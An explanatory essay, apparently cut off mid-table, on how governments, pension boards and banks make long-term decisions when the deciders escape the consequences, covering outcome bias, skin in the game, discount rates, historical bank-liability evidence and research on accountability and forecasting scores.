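# How institutions make serious decisions when deciders will not bear the consequences

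## What is a serious decision, and how can a decider be spared its consequences?

In October 2026 Finland's government licensed the world's first permanent store for spent nuclear fuel, which must stay sealed in bedrock for 100,000 years. Every minister who approved the licence will have died by the time the store is full, which will be in the 2120s according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026).

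Governments, pension boards and companies make many decisions whose benefits and harms fall mostly on other people, much later. Düvel and Schmidt (2026), in *The obligation to long-term governance*, define a long-term problem as a very undesirable outcome that people can foresee and avoid today, but that will appear only or mainly after about 20 years or more. Their examples include climate change and nuclear waste. In their account, the delay means that the people who will live with the result have no vote on it, and that later officials can easily undo what current officials begin.

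### Five marks of seriousness

A serious decision is one whose makers do five things that an outsider can check:

- They examine alternatives, including the option of waiting, and record why they rejected the others.
- They state how uncertain they are, with ranges or probabilities where they have them.
- They accept costs now, in money, votes or convenience, instead of leaving the whole bill to their successors.
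- They revise the plan when the evidence goes against it.
- They follow through, so that budgets, staff and deadlines match the announcement.

A serious decision does not require good motives. An official who does all five things on the list out of fear of the auditors has still decided seriously. Good motives are also not enough, so a minister who worries sincerely about the next century but funds nothing has not made a serious decision.

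Several of the marks closely resemble "vigilant problem-solving", the psychologist Irving Janis's remedy for "groupthink", in which advisers conform and leaders stifle dissent. As Kelman, Sanders and colleagues summarise it in *Tell It Like It Is* (2014), a vigilant leader gathers advisers with different knowledge, asks for dissent, examines the costs and risks of the favoured option and changes course if the discussion warrants it. This is good deliberation, but it can go on indefinitely. Kelman and colleagues interviewed 20 heads of US federal agencies and similar bodies, ten whom experts had nominated as outstanding and ten drawn at random. Both groups described much the same vigilant habits, but the outstanding executives valued decisiveness more. This led the researchers to suspect that "paralysis by analysis" may be at least as great a danger in government as groupthink. The sample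 is tiny and the evidence rests on the executives' own accounts. Even so, the warning is relevant to long-term problems, where one more study is always an alternative to paying for something, and it is a reason to keep cost and follow-through among the marks.

### Why results cannot be the test

Grading a decision by how it turns out can take too long to be useful. The Finnish store is meant to provide safe storage for at least 100,000 years and perhaps a million, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository*, and we would have to wait that long to see whether it had worked. Even a pension promise that falls due in 40 years will outlast most of the board members who made it.

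Prompt results also mislead people about whether a decision was good. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a 55-year-old man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. The decision to operate scored 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the students knew everything relevant that the physician had known. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. The decision to operate scored 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. A gap remained even among the 44 participants who said the outcome should not count.

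Baron and Hershey accept two uses of outcomes. Someone who does not know what the decider knew may reasonably take a disaster as a sign of a bad decision, and everyone can learn the odds from the results of a run of similar decisions. Both uses require results that arrive while somebody can still act on them. Learning the odds also requires many similar cases, and a country may build only one repository.

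American pension law already judges decisions by the decider's conduct. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) requires people who run private retirement plans to act prudently. According to the US Department of Labor's proposed rule *Fiduciary Duties In Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026), courts assess prudence by looking at how those people investigated an investment at the time, and ignore how it later performed.

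Grading deciders by their conduct would be a poor substitute for grading them by results if the two were unrelated. The available evidence comes mostly from foreign policy. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, checked US presidents' handling of 19 crises for seven symptoms of defective decision-making, while outside experts rated the outcomes. Crises with more symptoms tended to have worse outcomes, both for American interests and for the level of international conflict. Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, found a similar link in 31 decisions taken between 1975 and 1993. The structure of the advisory group and its handling of information predicted the outcome, while stress and time pressure mattered very little.

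These studies deserve some caution because their scores depend on the accuracy of the histories used. Newer evidence on the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 cases, suggests that the sources for it were incomplete. Historians also know how each crisis ended, so their accounts of the process may reflect the bias that Baron and Hershey measured. Crises also tend to resolve quickly, so applying the finding to decisions whose consequences unfold over centuries is an extrapolation, though a more sensible one than assuming that care makes no difference.

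Some marks of a serious decision are easier to fake than others. A ministry can commission a report on alternatives it never meant to consider, but it would have a much harder time pretending to have spent the money.

### Three ways to escape the consequences

A decider's exposure is how much the result affects him or her personally, for better or worse, through money, career, legal liability or bodily harm. An unexposed decider makes the choice but will not bear the result, which can happen in three ways.

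One way a decider can be spared the consequences is to leave office or die before they arrive. Caney's *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term* gives the example of David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director. Asked in 1981 about the coming shortfall in Social Security, the US state pension, Stockman reportedly replied that he saw no reason to spend "a lot of political capital on some other guy's problem in 2010".

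Deciders can also stay in their jobs while somebody else bears the losses. Taleb and Sandis (2013) point out in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* that bankers and corporate managers collect bonuses in good years but do not hand over "reverse bonuses" in bad ones. By their figures, investors in the US stock market lost up to two trillion dollars between 2000 and 2010 compared with holding cash or treasury bills, while managers received more than 400 billion dollars in pay.

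The last way to be spared the consequences is to have no personal future to lose, as with an AI system that takes over a human operator's decisions. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) uses the term "accountability asymmetry" for the resulting mismatch, in which the system selects the action and the people and institutions around it bear the consequences.

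The distinction matters because remedies that work for one kind of decider do not work for others. A rule that takes back bonuses can penalize a banker who is alive and solvent, but not a minister who died 50 years ago or a piece of software, which receives no bonus.

Moral hazard, one of three older ideas from economics and law that address parts of this problem, is the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss. A driver with full insurance may park less carefully, and a bank that expects a rescue may lend more freely. An insurer can respond by raising the premium, but people who are not yet born have no way to respond to decisions that will harm them.

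The principal-agent problem is broader. An agent acts on behalf of a principal, as a manager does for a shareholder or a minister for a voter. The agent usually knows more than the principal and may want something different. Principals try to reduce these differences by watching the agent, paying for good results and dismissing for bad ones, all of which require the principal to be around.

Fiduciary duty is a legal answer to the same gap. A fiduciary manages something for other people and must put their interests first. The US Department of Labor's *Meeting Your Fiduciary Responsibilities*, a guide for employers, explains that those who run a retirement plan must act solely in the interest of its members. It advises them to write down their decisions and the reasons for them, and warns that anyone who breaches the basic standards may have to repay the plan's losses personally. Trustees who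 investigate properly meet the standard of prudence even if the plan then loses money. Because liability depends on their conduct, a court can judge them long before the last pension falls due, provided someone is able to bring the case.

### The skin-in-the-game thesis

Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, and Sandis, a philosopher, propose the much more general rule that anyone whose action could harm others, even if the harm is unlikely, should also risk some harm from it. They call this having skin in the game.

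Part of Taleb and Sandis's case is deterrence. They cite the code of Hammurabi, about 3,800 years old, which condemned a builder to death if his house collapsed and killed its owner. The builder always knows more than the inspector about where he cut corners, and the foundation is the best place to hide shortcuts. So where risks are hard to see and the agent knows more than the principal, they hold that no other method of managing risk can replace exposing the agent to the losses. They also argue, in a point economists tend to overlook, that exposure removes bad risk-takers as well as deterring them. Reckless drivers eventually crash and stop endangering others, whereas a forecaster who never suffers for his errors can go on making them. Both arguments rest on a moral objection to keeping the gains from a risk and passing the losses to someone else.

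They also give the worry a mathematical form. Suppose a fund manager takes a share s of every year's gain, pays nothing back after a loss, and loses the job the first time a loss occurs. If F is the chance of a gain in any year and G is the average gain, the manager's expected total pay is about:

s × G × F / (1 − F)

The formula leaves out the size of the loss. Suppose a manager with a 20% share can choose between two funds. The sound fund gains 2 with probability 0.6 and loses 1 with probability 0.4, so investors make 0.8 a year on average before fees. The manager can expect 0.2 × 2 × 1.5, or 0.6 in all. The dangerous fund gains 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 with probability 0.1. Investors lose 1.1 a year on average, yet the manager can expect 0.2 × 1 × 9, or 1.8 in all. The worse fund pays its manager three times as much, and its accounts look excellent in most years. Even if a harm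 is certain, a decider who retires before it arrives would likewise be spared its consequences.

Taleb and Sandis qualify the rule in ways that critics sometimes miss. They call exposure necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and concede that having their own money at stake may lead overconfident chief executives to take more risk. They count a damaged reputation as exposure, but doubt that it restrains officials whose mistakes have delayed effects that nobody can trace back to them. Where a society cannot impose exposure, they want it to change the system so that errors do less harm.

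Evidence could refute the thesis's claim about behaviour, but no experiment can settle its moral claim. If care depends on exposure to consequences, unexposed people should hide risks and leave burdens for later. Any careful decision about the next century should also depend on something its makers personally have at stake, such as a reputation, a career or a legal liability. Careful decisions without such a stake would count against the thesis. The more things qualify as a stake, the harder the thesis is to refute, so researchers testing it have to specify in advance what the decider stood to lose.

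### How a discount rate shrinks the future

A decider can also make distant consequences small on paper. The usual instrument is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a future cost or benefit is reduced to give its value today:

PV = B / (1 + r)^t

PV is the present value, B the size of the future benefit or harm, r the discount rate and t the number of years until it arrives. For a harm of 1,000,000, the formula gives these values today:

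| Discount rate | Harm in 10 years | Harm in 30 years | Harm in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 508,000 | 131,000 | 1,150 |
| 3% | 744,000 | 412,000 | 52,000 |
| 1% | 905,000 | 742,000 | 370,000 |

Over ten years, the choice of discount rate changes the harm's present value by less than a factor of two. Over a century, the present value is about 320 times as high at 1% as at 7%. A safety measure that costs 10,000 today and would certainly prevent the harm in 100 years is worth five times its price at 3%. At 7% it is worth less than its price, even though the facts about the harm are the same.

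One respectable reason for discounting is that money invested now can grow enough to compensate the victims later. At 7% a year, 1,150 becomes about a million in a century. But someone has to set the 1,150 aside, earn 7% throughout and keep every later government from spending it. A decider who discounts at 7% but saves nothing benefits from the calculation without providing the compensation that justified it.

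Over very long periods, a constant discount rate makes future harm count for almost nothing. Even at 1%, a harm of 1,000,000 that occurs a thousand years from now counts for about 48 today. Spent nuclear fuel takes about 100,000 years to fall to the radioactivity of the original uranium ore, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). Over that span, any of the three rates reduces the present value of the harm to practically zero.

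The person who picks the discount rate often has an interest in the result. A pension board that assumes a higher rate, for example, reports owing less to its future pensioners. A statement of uncertainty must therefore cover the discount rate. A serious decider gives the rate, explains why it was chosen, and shows what the decision would look like at a lower rate.

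## Does a personal stake make people decide better?

In their skin-in-the-game rule, Taleb and Sandis assume that a personal stake changes how people decide. It might make them work harder at a decision, stop them gambling with other people's money, or make them better at judging what is true and what is likely to happen. These effects are easy to confuse because one careful decision can involve them all. A banker who stands to lose his house may read the loan files more closely and turn down a reckless borrower, but still not foresee a depression.

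### More effort, same mistakes

Psychologists have documented many systematic errors in reasoning, mostly in experiments that paid participants little or nothing. Economists have often replied that people would get the answers right if enough money were at stake. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested that claim on 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where the researchers could afford to offer more than a month's income for a correct answer.

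Each student first answered two questions for no bonus, and then two questions of another type for a bonus. In some sessions, chosen at random, the bonus was 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30). In the others it was 13,000 shillings, more than the median student's monthly income of 12,000. The questions covered four well-known errors: ignoring how common something is to begin with, letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, failing to test an "if-then" rule properly, and settling for an intuitive answer that is wrong.

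One question concerned a 40-year-old woman whose routine mammogram is positive. The students learned that 1% of women screened at that age have breast cancer, that the test is positive for 80% of those who have it, and that it is also positive for 9.6% of those who do not. They had to estimate the chance that this woman has cancer. A typical mistake is to answer 80%, which ignores how rare the disease is. Of every 1,000 women screened, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 also test positive. The chance is therefore:

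8 / (8 + 95) ≈ 7.8%

About 11% of answers to questions in this form came within five percentage points of the correct figure when the bonus was small, compared with about 8% when it was a hundred times as large. The difference could easily be due to chance.

The students noticed the money, spending 39% longer on each question for the large bonus than for the small one, an average of 72 extra seconds. The extra time clearly helped on only one type of question, in which a tempting answer is wrong but easy to check. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10, but it costs 5. The large bonus raised the share of correct answers to such questions from 38% to about 48%. Enke and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement on the other tasks. They could rule out gains of more than three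 or four percentage points on the most abstract questions, but a gain of 14 to 18 points remains possible on those with more familiar wording.

They argue that most of these problems require "the right way of looking at the problem", which effort alone does not supply. Another of their tasks supports this. A friend claims that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown, and the student must turn over only those that could prove him wrong. The correct choice is the 8 and the brown card, but only 14% of answers were right. The students also received a logically identical problem about a bar where drinkers of alcohol must be at least 18. The cards showed beer, soda, 16 and 25, and 57% of answers correctly picked beer and 16. Changing the story improved the answers far more than multiplying the bonus by a hundred did.

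Even specialists overestimated the effect of the bonuses. The researchers asked 68 people, mostly experimental economists, to forecast the results. On average, they predicted that the small bonus would improve performance by about 25% and the large one by another 25%.

The experiment is a limited guide to how ministers or bankers behave. The students worked alone, in a single session, and could not ask a statistician for help, though a decider with a lot to lose might hire one. The students also stood to win a bonus, whereas Taleb and Sandis are mainly concerned with losses. A single session also could not test their argument that exposure gradually removes bad risk-takers. The experiment does rule out the simpler idea that people already know how to reason well and only need an incentive to do so.

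### Choosing for someone else

In the experiments reported in *Risk taking on behalf of others*, participants did not consistently take more risk with another person's money than with their own. In a given task, about a third took more risk for the other person than for themselves and about a third took less. Only 3% leaned the same way in all three tasks. Yet the participants shared the common assumption that others are freer with money that is not their own.

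*Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) pooled 78 effect sizes from 49 studies with 7,576 participants. Each study compared the risks people took for themselves with the risks they took for a person or group who had no say in the choice. The average difference was 0.009 standard deviations, which is practically zero.

That average hides differences between kinds of decision. The table gives results in standard deviations, and a positive number means that people took more risk for others than for themselves.

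| Kind of decision | Effect sizes | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Personal relationships | 9 | +0.55 |
| Medical | 15 | −0.27 |
| Financial, overall | 54 | +0.01 |
| Financial, only gains possible | 24 | +0.16 |
| Financial, only losses possible | 12 | −0.26 |
| Financial, gains with a possible loss | 18 | −0.02 |

People choosing for themselves tend to avoid risk when they can only gain and take risks when they can only lose. Both tendencies seem to weaken when the money belongs to someone else, perhaps because the decider feels less fear and excitement, though the result for gains narrowly missed statistical significance. This plausibly explains the financial results, and if it does, some distance from the consequences could make a decision slightly more even-handed. For medical choices, Batteux and colleagues suggest that people expect more blame if a risk they took for a patient goes wrong.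 The result for relationships deserves less weight because all those studies used or adapted one set of scenarios.

Other reviews also find small average differences. Pavel Atanasov's earlier review of 18 studies, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), found that people were slightly more cautious when deciding for others, by 0.15 standard deviations. The difference appeared only when a loss was possible. *Decision making for others involving risk* (Polman and Wu, 2020) found an average difference of 0.10, but much larger differences, of 0.66 to 0.78 and in the opposite direction, in studies that asked people to imagine high-stakes choices.

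Those large effects were worth testing again with people who decide for others at work. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, ran four experiments with 1,337 Norwegian professionals and other employees. Financial advisers chose a pension investment for themselves or for a client, and managers in a municipality and a hospital made a choice about layoffs. Mayiwar found no consistent difference between deciding for oneself and deciding for others, either in the risks participants took or in how analytically they said they had thought. But in all four experiments, participants took more risk when the same options were described as losses than as gains. The scenarios were hypothetical, and the three workplace experiments were too small to detect a slight difference reliably.

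The typical experiment on choosing for others does not test the incentives of the fund manager from the previous section, who keeps a share of the gains and returns nothing after a loss. In these experiments the recipient gets the whole outcome, good or bad, so the decider neither gains nor loses from a gamble. Many of the financial studies also paid out only a few dollars, euros or pounds. The results suggest that people do not become reckless merely because someone else will bear the consequences. The best evidence on whether they become reckless when they stand to profit from it, a problem known as moral hazard, comes from banking.

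### The bankers whose wives kept their property

A fair test compares deciders who profit from risk and differ in little except what they can lose. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2018) found such a group among the presidents of New England's national banks between 1867 and 1880.

Shareholders in these banks had "double liability". If a bank failed and could not repay its depositors, its shareholders lost their investment, and the regulator could demand up to the same amount again from their other assets. Bank presidents were usually large shareholders, with an average stake of 20% at the banks for which records survive. There was no deposit insurance, and the banks were too small to expect a rescue.

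How much a bank president could lose depended partly on when he had married. Under common law, a wife's movable property became her husband's when they married, and his creditors could take it. Between 1844 and 1862, all six New England states passed laws that let a wife keep her own property and protected it from her husband's creditors, but the laws applied only to new marriages. So if two banks in the same county and under the same regulator failed, the president who had married before the law might lose everything his household owned, while the wife of the one who had married after it would keep her inheritance.

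The researchers identified the presidents in marriage records and the census and compared the banks run by each group. The protected presidents, who had married after a law took effect, were about ten years younger on average, so the researchers allowed for age, age at first marriage and local conditions. Much of the variation came from widowers. Of the protected presidents, 45% had remarried after a wife's death, compared with 11% of the others. This helps the comparison because men could not easily control when they were widowed. Koudijs and colleagues also found no sign that future bankers had timed their weddings to gain protection.

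Banks with protected presidents borrowed more. In 1873, the average bank held loans and securities worth 1.34 times its own capital, and the ratio was about 0.07 to 0.10 higher at banks whose presidents had protection. That difference would move a typical bank from the middle of the ranking by this ratio to roughly the top third. Among only the banks that changed presidents, there was still a difference, but it was smaller and less certain.

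Protected presidents were also slower to admit losses. Their banks had no more overdue loans than other banks before the crisis, but they wrote fewer of them down. Writing off a bad loan usually forced a bank to cut its dividend, so a president with a large shareholding had a reason to renew the loan and hope it would be repaid. Writing it off meant accepting a loss now, which is one of the marks of a serious decision. Protected presidents also broke the lending rules more, such as by lending one customer more than a tenth of the bank's capital. In the published version (2021), Koudijs and colleagues describe some of the loans as fraudulent.

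The panic of 1873 began a depression that lasted until 1878. From 1877, when banks started writing off bad debts in earnest, losses at banks with protected presidents were higher than at other banks by about 5% of their 1873 capital. Their deposits in 1877 were also down by about 13% more than at other banks. The differences in borrowing and losses were largest where the president's wife came from a relatively rich family and the law therefore shielded more of the household's wealth.

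One example is Elijah Drew, a former lumber merchant who started the Eleventh Ward Bank in Boston in 1872 and owned about 15% of it. He had married his second wife after the Massachusetts law, and she inherited $250,000 in 1873. The bank examiner complained for years about low reserves and creative bookkeeping, and reported in 1877 that "new notes take up old ones, and keep the debt alive". That January a large borrower defaulted and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The regulator claimed $140,000 from Drew and collected nothing. Mrs Drew had promised to support the bank, but changed her mind when she learned how much it had lost.

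Another protected president, Edwin McNeil of Connecticut, concentrated his bank's lending on a local railroad, although the examiner objected that this broke the rules. The railroad did well in the depression and McNeil kept paying healthy dividends, so anyone who judged him by results would have called him a sound banker.

Restraint can also be excessive. A president afraid of losing the family home might refuse to finance a promising new business, and safer banks would then mean slower growth. The researchers checked this with a sample of about 1,000 manufacturers from the 1870 census. Steam engines were expensive, so firms usually needed credit to buy one. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam, but it made no difference whether the local bank presidents had protection. In this case, then, there is no sign that the extra risk had any benefit. The researchers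 call this evidence only suggestive, and it covers a single technology.

Two other studies that Koudijs and colleagues cite also found that people took less risk when they had more to lose. Schoenherr found that Korean managers took more risk after a change in bankruptcy law let them keep their jobs when a firm failed. Cole, Kanz and Klapper gave loan officers different pay schemes in an experiment, and those with more to lose from bad loans screened applicants more thoroughly and chose safer ones. Unlike the students in Nairobi, the loan officers could use their extra effort to find out something relevant, namely which borrowers were likely to repay.

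### The chief executives who lost fortunes

The 2008 financial crisis seems to be evidence against the idea that a personal stake makes people decide better. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) examined 95 American banks and other lenders. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in his own bank worth more than eight times his pay for that year. If a personal stake makes people more prudent, the banks whose chiefs had the most to lose should have come through the crisis best.

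Banks whose chief executives had larger stakes in them did somewhat worse in the crash. A stake one standard deviation larger went with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower over 2007 and 2008, and a return on equity 10.5 points lower in 2008. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence that the chief executives sold their shares before the crash, and many lost enormous sums. They think it most likely that these executives took risks they sincerely believed were good for shareholders, and were wrong.

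Bhagat and Bolton (2011) argue instead that pay schemes encouraged bank executives to take excessive risks that benefited them at the expense of long-term shareholders. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a loss. An executive whose shares collapsed in 2008 lost a fortune on paper, but may still be rich from earlier bonuses and share sales. Several studies cited by Koudijs and colleagues found that managers of failed banks, including Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, had earned more just before the failure than they lost afterwards. On this view, the chief executives had less at stake than their shareholdings suggest.

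It also matters what kind of stake a decider has. A modern shareholder can lose only the money invested, while the New England presidents could lose more. Suppose a bank has 10 of its own capital and 90 of deposits. It can make safe loans that will be worth 104 in a year, or risky loans that will be worth either 120 or 80 with equal probability. The risky loans are worse on average, at 100. If depositors receive no interest, the shareholders are left with:

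| Loans and liability rule | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe loans, either rule | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Risky loans, limited liability | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Risky loans, double liability | 30 | −10 | 10 |

Under limited liability, the shareholders do better with the risky loans because the depositors or their insurer absorb the last 10 of the loss. Giving the chief executive more shares strengthens that temptation. Under double liability, the shareholders prefer the safe loans. But if the president's wealth legally belongs to his wife, the regulator cannot collect the extra 10, and the risky loans become attractive again. The example is much simpler than a real bank, but it shows how owning shares could make a banker careful under double liability in 1870 and reckless under limited liability in 2006.

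Koudijs and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the conflicting evidence. They note that in the American banking crisis of 1893, when double liability still applied, banks were less likely to fail if their managers owned more of the shares.

The chief executives kept their shares, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate gamble, so misjudgement probably explains a good part of what happened in 2008. The New England evidence is still stronger on how a personal stake affects decisions. Chief executives' shareholdings were not assigned at random, and a confident executive may both keep more shares and take more risk. The New England evidence relies on a change in marriage law, which is much less likely to have applied mainly to confident bankers.

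### Stakes that arrive in time

These studies support a narrower claim than the skin-in-the-game thesis. A personal stake can make people try harder. It can also discourage them from leaving losses to others, provided that they can really lose what they have staked. But it does little to improve their judgement when the problem is hard to understand. The bank chiefs of 2006, for example, had strong reasons to judge mortgage risk correctly and still misjudged it.

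Almost all of this evidence concerns losses that arrive quickly. The Nairobi lab paid its students within 24 hours. The bank chiefs lost their fortunes within about two years, and the New England presidents faced the consequences within a decade or so. A pension board member who will one day draw on the fund has a longer stake, but it still falls within a lifetime. Nobody has run a comparable test on decisions whose results take a century to appear, after the people who made them have died.

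Penalties for conduct could work before a bank fails. The examiner had Drew's misleading accounts by 1874, three years before the bank collapsed, and advised Drew not to pay a dividend. Drew ignored the advice. The regulator could punish breaches of the lending rules only by revoking a bank's charter, which it seldom did.

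## Does having to justify a decision improve it?

Boston bank president Elijah Drew answered to an examiner for years but kept renewing bad loans. Even so, the usual remedy for officials with little of their own at stake is to make them explain their decisions. This is cheaper than making them buy shares, and it can begin long before anyone knows how a decision turned out.

Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify oneself "accountability". *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research on when it reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. Tetlock later summed up the findings in an interview with the journalist Julie Beck, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*. He said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. It helps when people know, before they make up their minds,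 that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know, provided they also feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

It also matters whether people think the audience questioning them has a right to influence them. In a passage from their review that Beck quotes, Lerner and Tetlock warn that people who think it has no such right may assert their views more vigorously or stop trying.

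### An audience with unknown views

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four disputed policies: affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, who was a liberal, a conservative or someone they knew nothing about. Some wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and the rest marked their position first.

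Trained readers then scored the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. A person who called capital punishment barbaric and left it at that scored 1. A person who thought some crimes cried out for it, but worried about executing the innocent, scored 3. The averages were:

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
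| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who did not know their audience's views and had not yet taken a position had no safe opinion to copy, so they looked for objections to their own views. Those who knew their audience's views shifted their positions towards them. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, the average position was 4.80 among people who answered anonymously, 5.49 among those expecting a liberal audience and 4.37 among those expecting a conservative one.

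People who had already recorded a position thought in simpler terms if they expected to have to justify it than if they did not. Those who expected to justify it mostly looked for reasons why they were right. Knowing from the start that they would have to explain themselves was not enough to prevent this.

The benefit was modest. Even the best group averaged well below 3, so many of its members still saw only one side of a question. Complex thoughts can also be wrong, and the experiment had no correct answers to check them against.

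Both failures also appear in settings closer to real management. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with staff from several advertising agencies, simulated a meeting about an advertisement. Managers who had to answer for their choices did not always stress the most accurate information, and sometimes favoured what the people they answered to would accept. Tetlock's example of defending past choices is Lyndon Johnson, who held to his policy in Vietnam.

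Fear of losing their jobs can make decision-makers even more defensive. In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, which Tetlock and colleagues describe, decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when they had little job security and answered to a sceptical board. An official who has spent ten years on a project is therefore a poor choice to review it, even under close questioning.

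### Judging the reasoning or the result

Process accountability means having to justify how one reached a decision, and outcome accountability means having to answer for how it turned out. When a decision's results will take a century, only process accountability is possible, so it matters whether it works as well as outcome accountability.

Early laboratory studies mostly favoured process accountability, but De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found an important limit in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*. In one experiment, participants learned to predict how popular mobile phones would be with elderly buyers, based on each phone's colour, shape and number of buttons. They saw the "actual" popularity score after each prediction. In the simple version, each feature raised or lowered the score independently. In the complex version,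 only combinations of features mattered, so red could raise the score of a tall phone but lower that of a wide one.

In three experiments, people who had to justify their method did better than people who had to answer for their accuracy, but only on simple tasks. De Langhe and colleagues argue that having to explain oneself encourages people to work out a rule for each feature but does not improve their memory for similar past cases, which is more useful when the features interact. That explanation applies better to a doctor or a buyer who has hundreds of past cases to draw on than to a government choosing its only waste repository.

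Even the advantage on simple tasks is uncertain. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen had people judge how poisonous pictured bugs were, with 144 participants in a complex task and 110 in a simple one. Those who had to explain 20 of their 250 practice judgements were no more accurate than those who explained none, and only slightly less confident just after explaining. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments may have found a gap because outcome accountability made judgements worse, rather than because process accountability improved them. But they paid everyone for accuracy, so all their participants had some outcome accountability.

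*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pooled nine experiments with 1,080 participants and found no overall difference in performance between the two kinds of accountability. On average, people did better under process accountability in the three simple tasks, by 0.96 standard deviations, and better under outcome accountability in the six complex ones, by 0.48. But results varied greatly within each group of tasks. The division into simple and complex is also debatable, since the two raters gave inventing new product ideas a complexity score of zero.

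Laboratory studies may also overstate the benefits of process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) points out that participants usually do not know what their evaluator considers good reasoning, so they face something like Tetlock's audience with unknown views. Employees generally do know, because their organisation has a manual. They can satisfy the organisation by following the approved steps, even when those steps are poor.

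### A score that rewards honesty

Outcome accountability has its own weakness because people can manipulate the measure. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, recall that division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying early for services, at a cost to the company. Forecasters can likewise choose easy questions, or insist that a failed prediction was right except for the timing.

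A good scoring rule removes at least the temptation to misstate a probability. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for any other. The best score is 0 and the worst is 2. Suppose an engineer gives a waste store a 75% chance of opening on time, and therefore a 25% chance of opening late. The score will be one of these:

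On time: (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

Late: (0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125

If the engineer really believes 75%, the score to expect is 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 1.125, or 0.375. Any other answer has a worse expected score:

| Reported chance of opening on time | Score if on time | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 75% | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.375 |
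| 90% | 0.020 | 1.620 | 0.420 |
| 100% | 0.000 | 2.000 | 0.500 |

In general, a forecaster who believes the probability is p but reports q can expect:

2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)²

The first part reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster cannot change it. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when q equals p.

The engineer has a reason to be honest but no stake in the store itself. This partly answers Taleb and Sandis's complaint about forecasters who never suffer for their errors. Shares in the project would be a worse incentive because they would give the engineer a motive to overstate its chances of success.

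The rule is weakest for rare disasters. A forecaster who believes a disaster has a 1% chance but reports zero can expect to lose only 2 × 0.01², or 0.0002 points. This penalty does not depend on the size of the disaster, just as the fund manager's pay did not depend on the size of the loss. An agency that cares about rare disasters would have to give those questions extra weight or check the reasoning behind a reported zero.

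### Ten months of forecasting

The largest comparison of the two kinds of accountability, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), used this score. It studied 1,850 volunteers in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from August 2014 to June 2015. The volunteers could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date, and could update their answers until each question closed.

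All the forecasters took a 90-minute course that taught them techniques such as checking how often similar events had happened before. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of accountability. One group was judged only on accuracy and received Brier scores. Another was judged on its reasoning and received a monthly process score. Half of that score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often, and half on other forecasters' ratings of the written explanations. The hybrid group was judged equally on accuracy and reasoning.

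The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and scored the result. They also showed the written explanations to outside forecasters and recorded how often a reader changed a forecast afterwards.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of averaged forecasts | Explanations that changed a reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Accuracy and reasoning | 0.297 | 9.9% |
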